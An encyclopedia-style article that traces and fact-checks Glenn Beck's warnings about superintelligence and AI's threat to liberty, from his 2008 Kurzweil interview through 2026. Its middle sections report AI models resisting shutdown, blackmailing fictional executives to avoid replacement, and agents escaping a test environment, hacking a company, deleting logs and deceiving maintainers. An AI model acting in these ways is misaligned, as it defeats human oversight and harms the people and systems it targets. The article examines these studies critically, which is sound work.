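# Glenn Beck's warnings about superintelligence

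## Who Glenn Beck is and what he said about AI before 2025

Glenn Beck is an American conservative broadcaster who co-founded Blaze Media and hosts *The Glenn Beck Program*, a weekday talk show on more than 400 radio stations. He has talked about machine intelligence on air since at least 2008, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. He argues that humans will lose control of such machines, and that until then the people who run them will use them against everyone else's liberty. He had made versions of both arguments for years, but his support for a ban was new. He had long told his audience that regulation was the wrong answer.

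The radio programme began on a Tampa station in 2000 and went national two years later. By 2009 the trade magazine *Talkers* ranked it third in the country by audience. Beck had a nightly television show on CNN's Headline News from 2006 to 2008, then moved to Fox News, where he drew as many as 3.4 million viewers in 2009. He left Fox in June 2011 and that September started a subscription internet channel, which he later renamed TheBlaze. In 2018 it merged with another conservative network, CRTV, to form Blaze Media. The company's staff write up his broadcasts for its website, mixing quotation with summary, so some of his remarks survive only in paraphrase.

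### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all of those tasks. People usually contrast both with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess or picking songs.

Beck gave his own definition of AGI in November 2023, in The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama*. He told listeners that existing AI "can do one thing really well", while AGI is like a person who can learn anything. "That's you," he said. "That's a person, at the highest level." His co-host Stu Burguiere added that it would run at infinite speed, and Beck agreed. A little later Beck said, "AGI is better than humans." His use of the term therefore overlaps with superintelligence. His description of existing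 AI was also imprecise, since ChatGPT could by then draft letters, translate and write computer code.

The singularity is harder to define, because Beck has used the word for several different things. It usually means a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that humans can no longer predict or control events. Beck took the word from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In January 2013 he used it for the moment when people and technology become indistinguishable, and also for the moment when machines surpass humans in intelligence. That December, TheBlaze (2013) reported that he saw a sign of the singularity in a telemarketing robot that seemed programmed to deny being one. He now described the singularity as a time when "you won't know the difference between reality and virtual reality". A convincing robocall is evidence of good imitation, which has little to do with runaway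 machine intelligence.

### Kurzweil and *Cowards*

Beck interviewed Kurzweil on his Headline News show on 30 May 2008 and told viewers he had been trying to book him for ten years. They discussed solar power, health and putting technology inside the body, and returned throughout the hour to exponential growth. Kurzweil argues in his "law of accelerating returns" that technology improves by repeated doubling, because each advance helps to produce the next. Ten doublings multiply a quantity about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold, so anyone who extends the recent past in a straight line will badly underestimate future progress. Beck has repeated this argument ever since.

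It also opens "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion", the last chapter of his June 2012 book *Cowards*. *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the chapter's text soon after the book came out. The chapter begins with a time traveller showing an iPhone to scientists in 1678, then presents Kurzweil as a reliable forecaster. According to the chapter, 78 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 8 per cent were roughly correct. Those figures match the marks Kurzweil gave himself in 2010, which were generous. For example, he had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards by 2009, and the chapter counts this as a success by treating music players as portable computers.

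The chapter calls Kurzweil's definition of the singularity vague and prefers an older idea, the intelligence explosion. If people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI, it can improve its own design without waiting for a human to have the next idea. Each improvement makes it better at making the next one, and after enough rounds it is smarter than all of humanity together. The chapter collects dates from people who took this seriously. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, expected some kind of singularity by 2048, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2100.

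A sidebar warns that humans could no more negotiate with such machines than chimpanzees can negotiate with humans, and that "every kind of AI we know how to build today" would want different things than we do. It recommends research into the mathematics of decision-making and ways of representing human preferences. It names two places doing that work, the Future of Humanity Institute in Britain and the Singularity Institute in America, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The chapter's citations draw heavily on the Singularity Institute's circle: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon, Louie Helm and Michael Anissimov. The chapter also cites Daniel Dewey's paper on how an AI could learn what to value.

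Outside the sidebar, the text is optimistic. It says that self-improving AI might cure cancer and even end death, and that "the machines won't be the problem; humans will be." The danger it describes comes from people who would hold AI back, such as entrenched executives, politicians, or a drug regulator that refuses to allow a cure.

Some LessWrong readers doubted that Beck had written this, though nobody in the thread settled the matter. One suspected a hoax. Another pointed out that Beck openly says his books are ghostwritten, and a third guessed that he had approved someone else's draft because the Kurzweil interview had left him sympathetic to the subject. Another commenter disagreed, thinking it very unlikely that Beck would let an assistant slip such views past him.

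Beck's unscripted remarks five months later give the doubters some support. Kurzweil returned on 20 November 2012, this time to TheBlaze TV, to discuss a new book. TheBlaze's *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012) reported his predictions that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, with people and machines deeply integrated. Beck accepted Kurzweil's forecasting record and remarked that more of his predictions seemed to have come true each time they met. He was much less comfortable with the future Kurzweil predicted. Danaylov (2012), in *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil*, quoted Beck asking what separated Kurzweil from somebody who worked in the eugenics programme of the 1930s. Beck also told Kurzweil that he avoided Google's search engine because using it would help to create artificial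 intelligence, and said, "I am torn because I just don't know how it's gonna end." The chapter is good evidence of what Beck would put his name to, but the interview, in which he was much more anxious, is a better guide to how he felt about the subject.

### Why he rejected regulation

On 17 January 2013 Beck spent a whole television show on what to do. "The answer is not, should not and cannot be regulation," he said, according to TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013). He said the answer was not "anti-technology" either. *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (2013) quotes him more fully, including his statement that the answer is "to be strong in ethics, and community and decency".

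His first reason was that nothing could stop the trend unless the government took away everyone's technology. He also thought legislators were so slow that any rule would be out of date by the time it passed. He used 3D printers as an example. Some politicians wanted to ban high-capacity gun magazines, but one of his guests, Cody Wilson, ran a group called Defense Distributed that had posted a printable design for one online. Wilson said people had downloaded it more than 50,000 times within a week. A ban does little once anyone with a printer can make the magazine at home. Beck granted that the same printers could do harm in the wrong hands, and compared technology to fire, which improves life for people who have mastered it but endangers those who lose control of it. He concluded that "the only way to survive is to tame ourselves".

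The example fits AI models that anyone can download, because, as with Wilson's file, no law can retrieve the copies. It fits the most capable models less well. Building those takes enormous data centres, which few companies can afford and which are too big to hide in a garage, so a government that wanted to stop the work would at least know where to look. Beck did not draw this distinction in 2013, when the machines he was discussing were still imaginary.

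Over the next few years, Beck repeatedly called for a moral debate about technology but not for rules. In February 2013 he discussed transhumanism, the aim of changing or extending human nature through technology. TheBlaze's *'Transhumanist Movement' Is Coming* (2013) quotes him asking what rights "endowed by our creator" could mean once people lose the idea of the soul and become creators themselves. "We need to have the moral and ethical debate," he said. A year later he turned to Google, which had bought eight robotics companies in little more than six months and was reportedly seeking closer ties with the military. In TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck Explains Why Google's Strengthening Relationship With the Military Should Alarm* (2014), Beck complained that he saw no one at the company or in government "contemplating the ethics or morality issues", and wondered when Google would be strong enough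 to overrule a senator or a president.

In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI needed government regulation. Beck responded in TheBlaze's *How do we train artificial intelligence when society has no moral foundation?* (2017) by asking how a society that cannot tell right from wrong could teach a machine the difference, rather than addressing Musk's proposal.

Meanwhile, Beck was reading more pessimistic books about AI. He urged listeners to read James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book about AI escaping human control. In TheBlaze's *Listen*, he said of AI, "It may mean the end of humans." *Glenn's bookshelf*, his list of recommended books, also came to include *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement.

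ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following April Beck was warning that it might be too late to switch AI off. "We have created Frankenstein," he said in TheBlaze's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (2023). He imagined a system that was ordered to protect the planet and concluded that it should kill all humans, which is close to the fear in the *Cowards* sidebar eleven years earlier. He still rejected regulation because, in the staff writer's paraphrase, it would lead to more government power. In 2013 he had objected instead that the state was too slow to control the technology. He again recommended personal changes, saying that people should stop worshipping their devices, rely more on one another and practise self-control.

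### *Dark Future* and the Great Reset

Beck's fear of government power is part of a larger theory that global elites plan to govern through banks and corporations, bypassing voters. He and Justin Haskins, then a writer at the free-market Heartland Institute, saw such a plan in the Great Reset, an initiative launched in June 2020 by the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, wanted governments and companies to use the recovery from the pandemic to remake their economies, with more weight on the environment and social goals. Beck and Haskins's first book on the Great Reset, published in 2022, concentrated on ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance standards and which investors can use to reward or punish them.

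*Dark Future: Uncovering the Great Reset's Terrifying Next Phase* (2023) extended the theory to technology. In the book, AI is one of the tools the same elites could use to manage a population, partly by making workers dispensable and partly through the values that designers build into the systems. The extract that TheBlaze ran is much milder and never mentions the Great Reset. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Disruption*, Beck explains narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, says he is glad that the last two do not yet exist, and spends most of his space on jobs. One of his examples is a 2018 contest in which software found the legal problems in five non-disclosure agreements with 94 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for twenty corporate lawyers. He then reveals that ChatGPT, told to imitate him, wrote the three preceding paragraphs almost entirely. He complains that it thinks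 he likes to say "folks" a lot, and says he had to edit a few words.

Critics call the Great Reset theory a conspiracy theory. They point out that the forum cannot pass laws or give companies orders, and that it openly published its programme, which mostly repackaged ideas it had promoted for years. The slogan that believers quote most often, about owning nothing and being happy, comes from a 2016 forum video based on an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken, who has said she was describing a possible future, not one she wanted. The writer Naomi Klein, a left-wing critic of Davos, objected in 2020 that the theory was drowning out fair complaints about corporate power. Some of what Beck and Haskins describe is real. Schwab did call for changes to every part of society, and large investors did press companies over ESG, a practice that people can reasonably oppose. But these facts do not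 amount to a coordinated plan for control, and nobody has produced good evidence of one.

Beck's worry about who designs AI does not depend on the plot. In the November 2023 broadcast he told listeners, "Don't fear the machine. Fear the people who are coding the machine." He pictured an AI that had to ration food and medicine in a shortage and sent them to the big cities because the population there was more diverse. He called this "maybe not probable, but possible". The scenario requires only a biased design and an official willing to let the AI decide.

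Between 2012 and 2023, Beck shifted from criticizing bureaucrats who would stifle progress to criticizing elites who would steer it, and his tone went from torn to alarmed. Throughout, he believed that progress would come faster than almost anyone expected and would be dangerous in the hands of people without virtue. If the trend was unstoppable and the real problem was human character, a law against building the machines made little sense, and through 2023 Beck had not proposed one.

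## His argument that humans will lose control of AI

Beck's argument is a sequence of stages. He gave the fullest version in a December 2025 broadcast, which Blaze Media's staff summarised in *18 months to dystopia* (2025). It runs as follows:

1. Narrow AI gives way to AGI.
2. AGI becomes superintelligence, possibly "overnight".
3. Superintelligence improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow, predict or control it.
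4. Humans must then merge with machines or be left behind.

The word "overnight" comes from a broadcast the previous July. The last step is the staff writer's paraphrase, though it resembles the future Kurzweil described to Beck in 2012.

All four steps concern how capable the machines become. A very capable machine might still do what its owners ask, so Beck also needs a reason to expect that it won't. He cites safety tests in which AI models resisted shutdown or blackmailed people.

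### Grok 4 and the approach of AGI

Beck's main evidence in 2025 that AGI was close was Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 9 July. *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (Axios, 2025) described a livestream in which Musk and his staff showed the model solving an advanced maths problem and estimating who would win the World Series. The article also noted that xAI was racing its rivals to satisfy investors' "wild expectations".

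In Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), Beck called the newly launched Grok 4 "maybe one of the last steps to AGI" and compared it to an alien life form. He also said it scored "100% on any test for any field", which cannot be right, because the same write-up gives its score on the ARC-AGI test as 16.2 per cent.

Grok 4's other results were also far from perfect. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that it scored 25.4 per cent without outside tools on that exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from more than 100 disciplines. The ARC-AGI figure is roughly correct, but it is an odd reason for alarm. Future Timeline (2025) put the score at 15.9 per cent on the test's second version, whose puzzles humans almost always solve. That was still the best score on the leaderboard at the time, and by December 2025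 ARC Prize, which runs the test, had verified a commercial model at 37.6 per cent. Beck would have had a stronger case if he had cited the rate of improvement. The best models now beat specialists at many kinds of intellectual work, so the first step of his argument has held up better than the evidence he gave for it.

His warning also reached Congress. On 16 July 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI and crime, and its chair, the Arizona Republican Andy Biggs, submitted the Blaze article. It is listed in the official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025). The committee had called the hearing to discuss fraud, identity theft and child exploitation, not superintelligence. Members can add articles to a hearing record without anyone checking their accuracy, and the filed copy still contains the 100 per cent claim.

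A better reason to worry about the launch was that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*), so outsiders could not tell what the company had tested for.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Beck has offered little direct support for an overnight jump. He once asked Grok 3, xAI's previous model, how fast it was growing. Blaze Media quoted it as answering that if it had been 15 years old twelve hours earlier, it "may be more like 20 or 25 this morning". The answer is worthless as evidence because a chatbot's underlying abilities stay much the same until its developers update it, and Grok 3 had no means of measuring its own growth.

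The intelligence explosion described in *Cowards*, which Beck now calls recursive self-improvement, is a more serious argument. In The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, a transcript of a broadcast from around the start of June 2025, he describes a moment when "code rewrites its own code, and gets stronger and stronger and stronger". That could explain a fast jump from AGI to superintelligence. In the December version, however, self-improvement begins only after superintelligence exists, which leaves the jump without a cause. If AGI turns into superintelligence overnight, it presumably does so by improving itself. The second and third steps are therefore one claim, and if self-improvement is slow, both are doubtful.

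In the June broadcast Beck also recalled a 2016 game of Go in which an AI played a move that, he said, nobody had considered in 2,500 years. That program played only Go. It is a good example of a machine surpassing people in one field, but it lacked general intelligence, so it does little to support his sequence.

He then argued that nobody could stop a self-improving system. "You can't pull the plug because we won't understand what we're unplugging," he said, in the cleaned-up quotation in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns of AI’s ‘quiet detonation’* (2025). This does not follow, because people can cut the power to a machine they do not understand. Beck came closer to a real difficulty when he asked what would happen if the data centre were running defence systems, factories or the stock market. People might then keep a dangerous system switched on because they depended on it. That could happen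 with quite ordinary AI, without an intelligence explosion.

Beck also worries that AIs will talk to one another in languages humans cannot follow. Earlier in 2025, he had played his listeners an example in The Glenn Beck Program's *Is This The Future of "AI Agents" in 2025?*. Two AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) were arranging a wedding booking by phone when they switched from English to a stream of electronic sounds. Human developers had created that sound code at a London hackathon, so it was not a secret language the agents had invented.

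The final step, merging or being left behind, is the weakest. Even if superintelligence arrives and nobody can control it, it might instead kill everyone or keep people comfortable and powerless. Beck played a clip of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, repeating Musk's joke that he was not looking forward to being a house cat. People could also decline to build superintelligence, as Beck had urged two months before the December broadcast. The write-up's evidence for merging is Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Its first trial patients were paralysed people who used the implant to control a computer, which is far from joining minds with a superintelligence.

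### The shutdown test

In May 2025, Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged an attempt to turn it off. Beck read a news report about this on air. "I think it's learned from us, gang," he said, and suggested that since people now deny their own creator, their creation might do the same and "kill its creator".

Palisade had given several models easy maths problems, warned them that a shutdown message might arrive before they finished, and told them to allow the shutdown. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, o3 interfered in 7 runs out of 100. Two other OpenAI models also interfered, codex-mini 12 times and o4-mini once. The models from Google, xAI and Anthropic complied every time. Beck didn't mention how often o3 interfered or that other models complied. He also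 left out Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding problems may reward a model more for getting past obstacles than for following instructions.

Some results were more dramatic in a follow-up study of thirteen models, which Thorstad (2026) reviewed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

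In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out why this happens by running a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with a warning to comply, the model failed to shut down immediately in 16 per cent of 1,000 runs, and its written reasoning showed that it was trying to finish the maths or save its work. When the researchers made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time they told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, which is when a machine with a strong fear of death should have resisted hardest. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting as well.

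The team concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders without a clear priority between them. It considered the test evidence of a risk of accidents, but weak evidence that models have an agenda of their own. A commenter on the post objected that if a model avoids shutdown to finish a job, almost any job gives it the same reason, and a more capable model will identify that reason more often. The commenter added that clear instructions may prevent this for now, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that being too persistent about one task is different from a general habit of self-preservation, and that the test gave no good evidence of such a habit.

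These results do not fit Beck's story about a creature turning on its maker, but they do not rule out the commenter's worry, which requires no hostility. Thorstad would still want more evidence before concluding anything about catastrophe, because no model in the follow-up study had a chance to do significant harm and most of the stubborn behaviour came from Grok 4.

### The blackmail test

According to the December write-up, AI is already "blackmailing engineers in safety tests". Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, gave more detail on Beck's programme. In an undated Blaze Media write-up, he says that a model discovered an executive's affair in a simulated company's emails and that "in 96, I think, percent of cases, they blackmailed the engineers".

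The figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Harris gave the highest of these rates, but even the lowest was very high.

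The percentages do not measure how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The people and the company were fictional, and the researchers had deliberately made the model choose between failing at its goal and causing harm. They wrote that real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. Harris told Beck's audience that the environment was simulated, and he said "if AI is uncontrollable", not that it already was. The Blaze writer went further in December, asking readers to imagine a personal AI assistant with access to their bank account getting them "in its crosshairs". The test gives a reason to check such assistants carefully before trusting them with money, but it does not show that they are likely to extort their owners.

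Anthropic later investigated the cause, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the problem to a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did little to teach it how to behave when it could act on its own. Faced with the emails, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. The researchers think it probably picked up those expectations from science fiction. Beck was discussing a different test when he said that AI has "learned from us", but his remark fits this one rather well.

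The behaviour also responded to training. One model misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of runs across three such tests. When the team trained it on examples of an AI declining to do wrong, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. This counts against the idea that AI models will inevitably turn on people, but it is not a complete solution, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test without making it trustworthy in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, yet it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

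### His dated forecasts

Beck's urgency depends on how soon he expects this to happen. According to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026), he has long said that AGI will upend society by 2030. Most of his shorter-term forecasts followed something a technology executive or investor had just said. In Blaze Media's *Your digital butler is coming*, for example, he was responding to a post about a new agent by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and in its *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026* (2026), he was responding to a podcast.

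| Date made | Claim | Source | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over many years | AGI will upend society by 2030 | Beck | Not yet due |
| Early 2025 | People who ignore AI will be "left in the dust" at work within 36 months, perhaps 18 | Beck | Too early at 18 months; the later date is in 2028 |
| June 2025 | AI will start improving itself, without human hands, within 12 months | Beck, after a talk by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Missed, though AI now helps to build AI |
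| July 2025 | This is "the last year" before things get "really weird" | Beck, after Musk's Grok 4 launch | Too vague to mark |
| July 2025 | AI agents for just about everyone in roughly a year | Beck, after Altman's post | Partly right: widely available, but not universal |
| December 2025 | AI agents will be standard technology by Christmas 2026 | None named | Close for software work, doubtful for most households |
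| December 2025 | The world will look vastly different in 18 months | Beck | Due in June 2027 |
| March 2026 | AGI will arrive in 2026 | Musk | Not met by Beck's definition |
| June 2026 | AGI is already here | Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Not met by Beck's definition |

Four of the nine rely on people who run or fund AI companies: Musk twice, Altman and Andreessen. A fifth relies partly on Schmidt. Jeff Brown, the guest in the early 2025 broadcast, sells investment research, and he too predicted AGI by 2026. Some of these people see models before release, so they may know things the public does not. They also profit when investors believe that AGI is near, and Beck rarely warns his audience about that.

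Beck sometimes adds to what his sources said. Altman had written that OpenAI had built many safeguards into its agent but "can't anticipate everything". Beck took this to mean that users "may not be able to get out of" the arrangement because the agent "will have everything on you". Altman had warned about unforeseen risks, not about agents trapping their users. According to the December write-up, Musk said that AGI had already been achieved, but on the podcast, recorded that same month, he said he expected it in 2026.

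Beck's predicted dates have also shifted. Early in 2025 he and Brown expected ordinary people to have AI agents by the end of that year. In July Beck gave it about another year, and the December write-up gave the date as Christmas 2026. His account of the point of no return has shifted too. In Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, Beck compared the singularity to a black hole, and in the broadcast with Brown he said that humanity was at the edge and "cannot turn around". According to Blaze's headline in July 2025, Grok 4 had only brought that point closer. In August 2026 he announced, "We are there," according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026).

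Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. In March 2026 Beck said AGI meant a system better at any topic "than the best human you can find". Today's models meet that standard in some fields but not all. If AGI only has to match a typical professional at most desk work, one could reasonably argue that it is here or very close.

### Whether the jump could be slow

Even if AGI arrives, it might take many years to become superintelligence, or never get there. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Researchers, human or artificial, must also run experiments to learn which ideas work, and those need chips and electricity. In the June 2025 broadcast, Beck himself relayed Schmidt's estimate that American AI would need another 90 gigawatts of power within three to five years, which Beck equated to 90 nuclear power plants. Nuclear plants take years to build, so if progress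 depends on them, governments and companies would have time to notice trouble and respond.

But better software can get more out of existing chips, so the shortage of power stations may not hold everything up. AI is also already doing some of the work. In the Anthropic research on blackmail, Claude drafted the practice dilemmas for its own training, criticised them, and rewrote the model answers. When the researchers skipped the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19 times as often. The researchers still chose the method and judged the results, so this was not the runaway process Beck describes, but it shows that an AI can greatly affect how the next version behaves. If people hand over more of this work each year, they could lose track of it gradually rather than overnight.

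Thorstad argues that even a superintelligent system would not necessarily resist shutdown. Staying switched on helps a system achieve most goals, but if one of its goals is human welfare, it has a reason to accept shutdown before it causes a disaster. Beck has not tried to show that AI systems will lack such goals or give them too little weight, which Thorstad argues people who predict catastrophe need to do.

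Events in the summer of 2026 suggested that the danger was not limited to contrived tests. Brangham and Norris reported for PBS in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and that some had tried to delete records of their actions. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent running on an Anthropic model had tried to get malicious code into a real software project and had deceived people to win approval for it. The institute said the agent did this "without specific prompting".

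Experts disagreed about what to conclude. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher interviewed by PBS, found the OpenAI incident alarming but mainly blamed the company for failing to contain its agents properly or monitor them. One system had recorded that its attack was "arguably unauthorized", and nobody acted on it. In *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to describing such systems as rogues, and said that the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's account unless Seth meant only that humans had set the goal. People had given the agents a task, and the agents pursued it by means nobody had asked for. The shutdown test had produced the same pattern, but without real targets.

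People temporarily lost control of these agents through poor containment and inattention, even though the agents were not superintelligent and had not redesigned themselves. Losing control of AI may therefore take fewer steps than Beck describes. Better engineering could prevent many such failures, and in the British case a human maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it. That safeguard works only while people can understand what the machines produce, and Beck expects people to lose that ability.

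## His argument that AI threatens liberty and human status

Beck's other argument would hold even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Obedient machines could help a government watch everyone at once, or help a company learn what its customers want and fear and use that against them. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck: Today’s tech could make Hitler look like a rookie* (2026), he told Allie Beth Stuckey, a fellow BlazeTV host, that "just the technology we have today" would have been "horrendous" in Hitler's hands. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AGI, so it is easier to check against past events.

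### Serfs and free will

Beck worries about the companies that run AI because they can see what their customers are working on. In Blaze Media's write-up of a broadcast about Grok, he recalled asking Kurzweil in 2011 how anyone could build a competitor to Google while using Google for the research. He said Google's AI would watch every keystroke, work out what the inventor was planning, finish it first and pass it to a company with far more money. In his comparison, "the lord of the manor takes your idea" and the inventor becomes a serf.

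Beck gave no example of an AI company doing this, but the European Commission accused Amazon of something similar in online retail. In 2022 Amazon promised the Commission that it would not use independent sellers' private data to compete with them. The comparison with serfdom is weaker, because serfs could not leave the manor, while somebody who distrusts one chatbot can switch to a rival or run a free model at home. Switching gets harder once a system has years of memories about its user. Beck and Burguiere discussed that kind of memory in the same broadcast, but didn't say it would make switching harder.

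Beck makes a bigger claim about manipulation. According to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026), he believes that AI developers have spent years using Google's data to "map" human brains, and that this will bring about "the death of free will". For much the same reason, he had objected to Mark Zuckerberg's plan to give lonely people AI friends. Companies do predict behaviour from searches and clicks, but the resulting statistical profiles don't map anyone's brain, and people can still ignore a well-aimed advertisement. The more serious worry is that AI may become much better than advertisers at changing minds. The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington* noted that Altman has warned of "superhuman persuasion" arriving well before general intelligence.

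Beck made a more careful argument in February 2026. In The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), he said people would willingly hand over their choices, because once an agent has done ten small chores well, they will soon give it an eleventh. By then it has their email, calendar, bank account and location. His own example was that he had once told listeners never to let a company scan their faces, but then gave in to Face ID because he was tired of typing passwords. He called the danger "delegation without wisdom". This argument doesn't depend on a secret science of the brain, but handing over a chore takes away someone's liberty only if they can't take it back, or if the agent quietly serves its maker instead of its user.

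### Stargate and surveillance

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm, announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. In his column *Glenn: Stargate's dark truth*, Beck called AI "the ultimate jailer" and said that its purpose was "controlling you", not helping people. He expected AI agents to make people dependent while watching them.

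He got the investment right, at $100 billion immediately and $400 billion later, but several of his other claims need correcting:

- **Larry Ellison.** Beck quotes Oracle's chairman as saying, "Citizens will have to be on their best behavior." Ellison said something very close to this at a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024, four months before the Stargate announcement. He was describing AI that would monitor police body cameras and other video. One of Stargate's backers evidently likes the idea of constant surveillance, but he wasn't describing Stargate.
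- **Three Mile Island.** Beck says Microsoft is buying the nuclear plant. Constellation Energy owns it, and agreed in 2024 to restart one reactor and sell Microsoft the electricity for 20 years. The reactor that partly melted down in 1979 is a different one.
- **MGX.** The firm does date from 2024, as he says. He calls the Emirati government "deeply aligned" with the World Economic Forum, which brings in his Great Reset theory. People can reasonably object to a foreign state investing in AI, but a financial stake does not by itself give the investor access to Americans' data.
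- **The self-preserving agent.** He mentions a test in which an AI agent, told to preserve itself, began designing ways to generate electricity. He doesn't name the test, so readers can't check it.

The fear of surveillance still has some basis. American intelligence agencies already buy personal data from commercial brokers, and a report that the Director of National Intelligence released in 2023 warned that some of it was as sensitive as the results of targeted spying. An agency has only enough staff to read a few people's records closely, but with AI it could read everyone's, and no company would have to build a special system to do it.

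Beck's advice has changed since the column, in which he told readers "You can't stop it" and recommended a movement for decentralisation and liberty. In August 2026, Blaze Media quoted him urging towns to bargain in public and refuse data centres unless the companies offered a great deal in return, such as an end to property tax or a fifth of everybody's electricity bill. This would give residents some power over the industry, but they would have no control over what the computers do once the town has agreed.

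### Sanders's plan for public ownership

Beck's distrust of governments and companies working together led him to attack a plan whose premise he shared. On 1 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed that the public take a half stake in the largest AI companies. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the companies had built AI from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations without permission or payment, so the public should share the proceeds. His bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock. As a shareholder, the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Sanders compared the resulting fund to Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

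Beck agreed with Sanders that the developers had "taken and built this entire system on your back". Both men also fear a few billionaires controlling the technology, and Sanders wrote that AI smarter than humans might "function independently", with possibly catastrophic results. But Beck begged his audience not to let the government "get deeper in bed with these AI companies", because he thought the government would gain the companies' power to manipulate people and use it for its own schemes.

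As evidence, Beck claimed that the government had made secret agreements during the covid pandemic and profited from royalties. The government did receive some royalties, as Moderna announced in early 2023 that it had paid $400 million for a licence to a technique used in its vaccine. The company disclosed this to investors, so the deal is a poor example of secrecy, but it does illustrate a conflict of interest, because the government was earning money from a product that it also regulated and promoted.

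The same objection applies to Sanders's fund. At 2026 prices it would hold about $7 trillion in shares and pay out 5 per cent a year, or roughly $1,000 for every American. Any safety rule that hurt the companies' profits could reduce everyone's payment. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and would rely on company dividends, though Sanders admitted that many AI firms make no profit. A government that needs those dividends has a reason to want the firms to grow quickly.

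The text that Sanders introduced on 18 June, after Beck's attack, partly addresses the worry about government control. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would choose them from a list supplied by Congress, no more than four could belong to one party, and separate seats would go to experts in AI safety and privacy. These rules make it harder for one administration to take over the companies, but politicians would still pick the people who control half of a powerful industry, which Beck would presumably oppose. Yet if the public owns nothing and the government imposes no rules, the companies' owners stay in charge. Regulators could restrain the companies without owning them, but Beck has spent years opposing regulation too.

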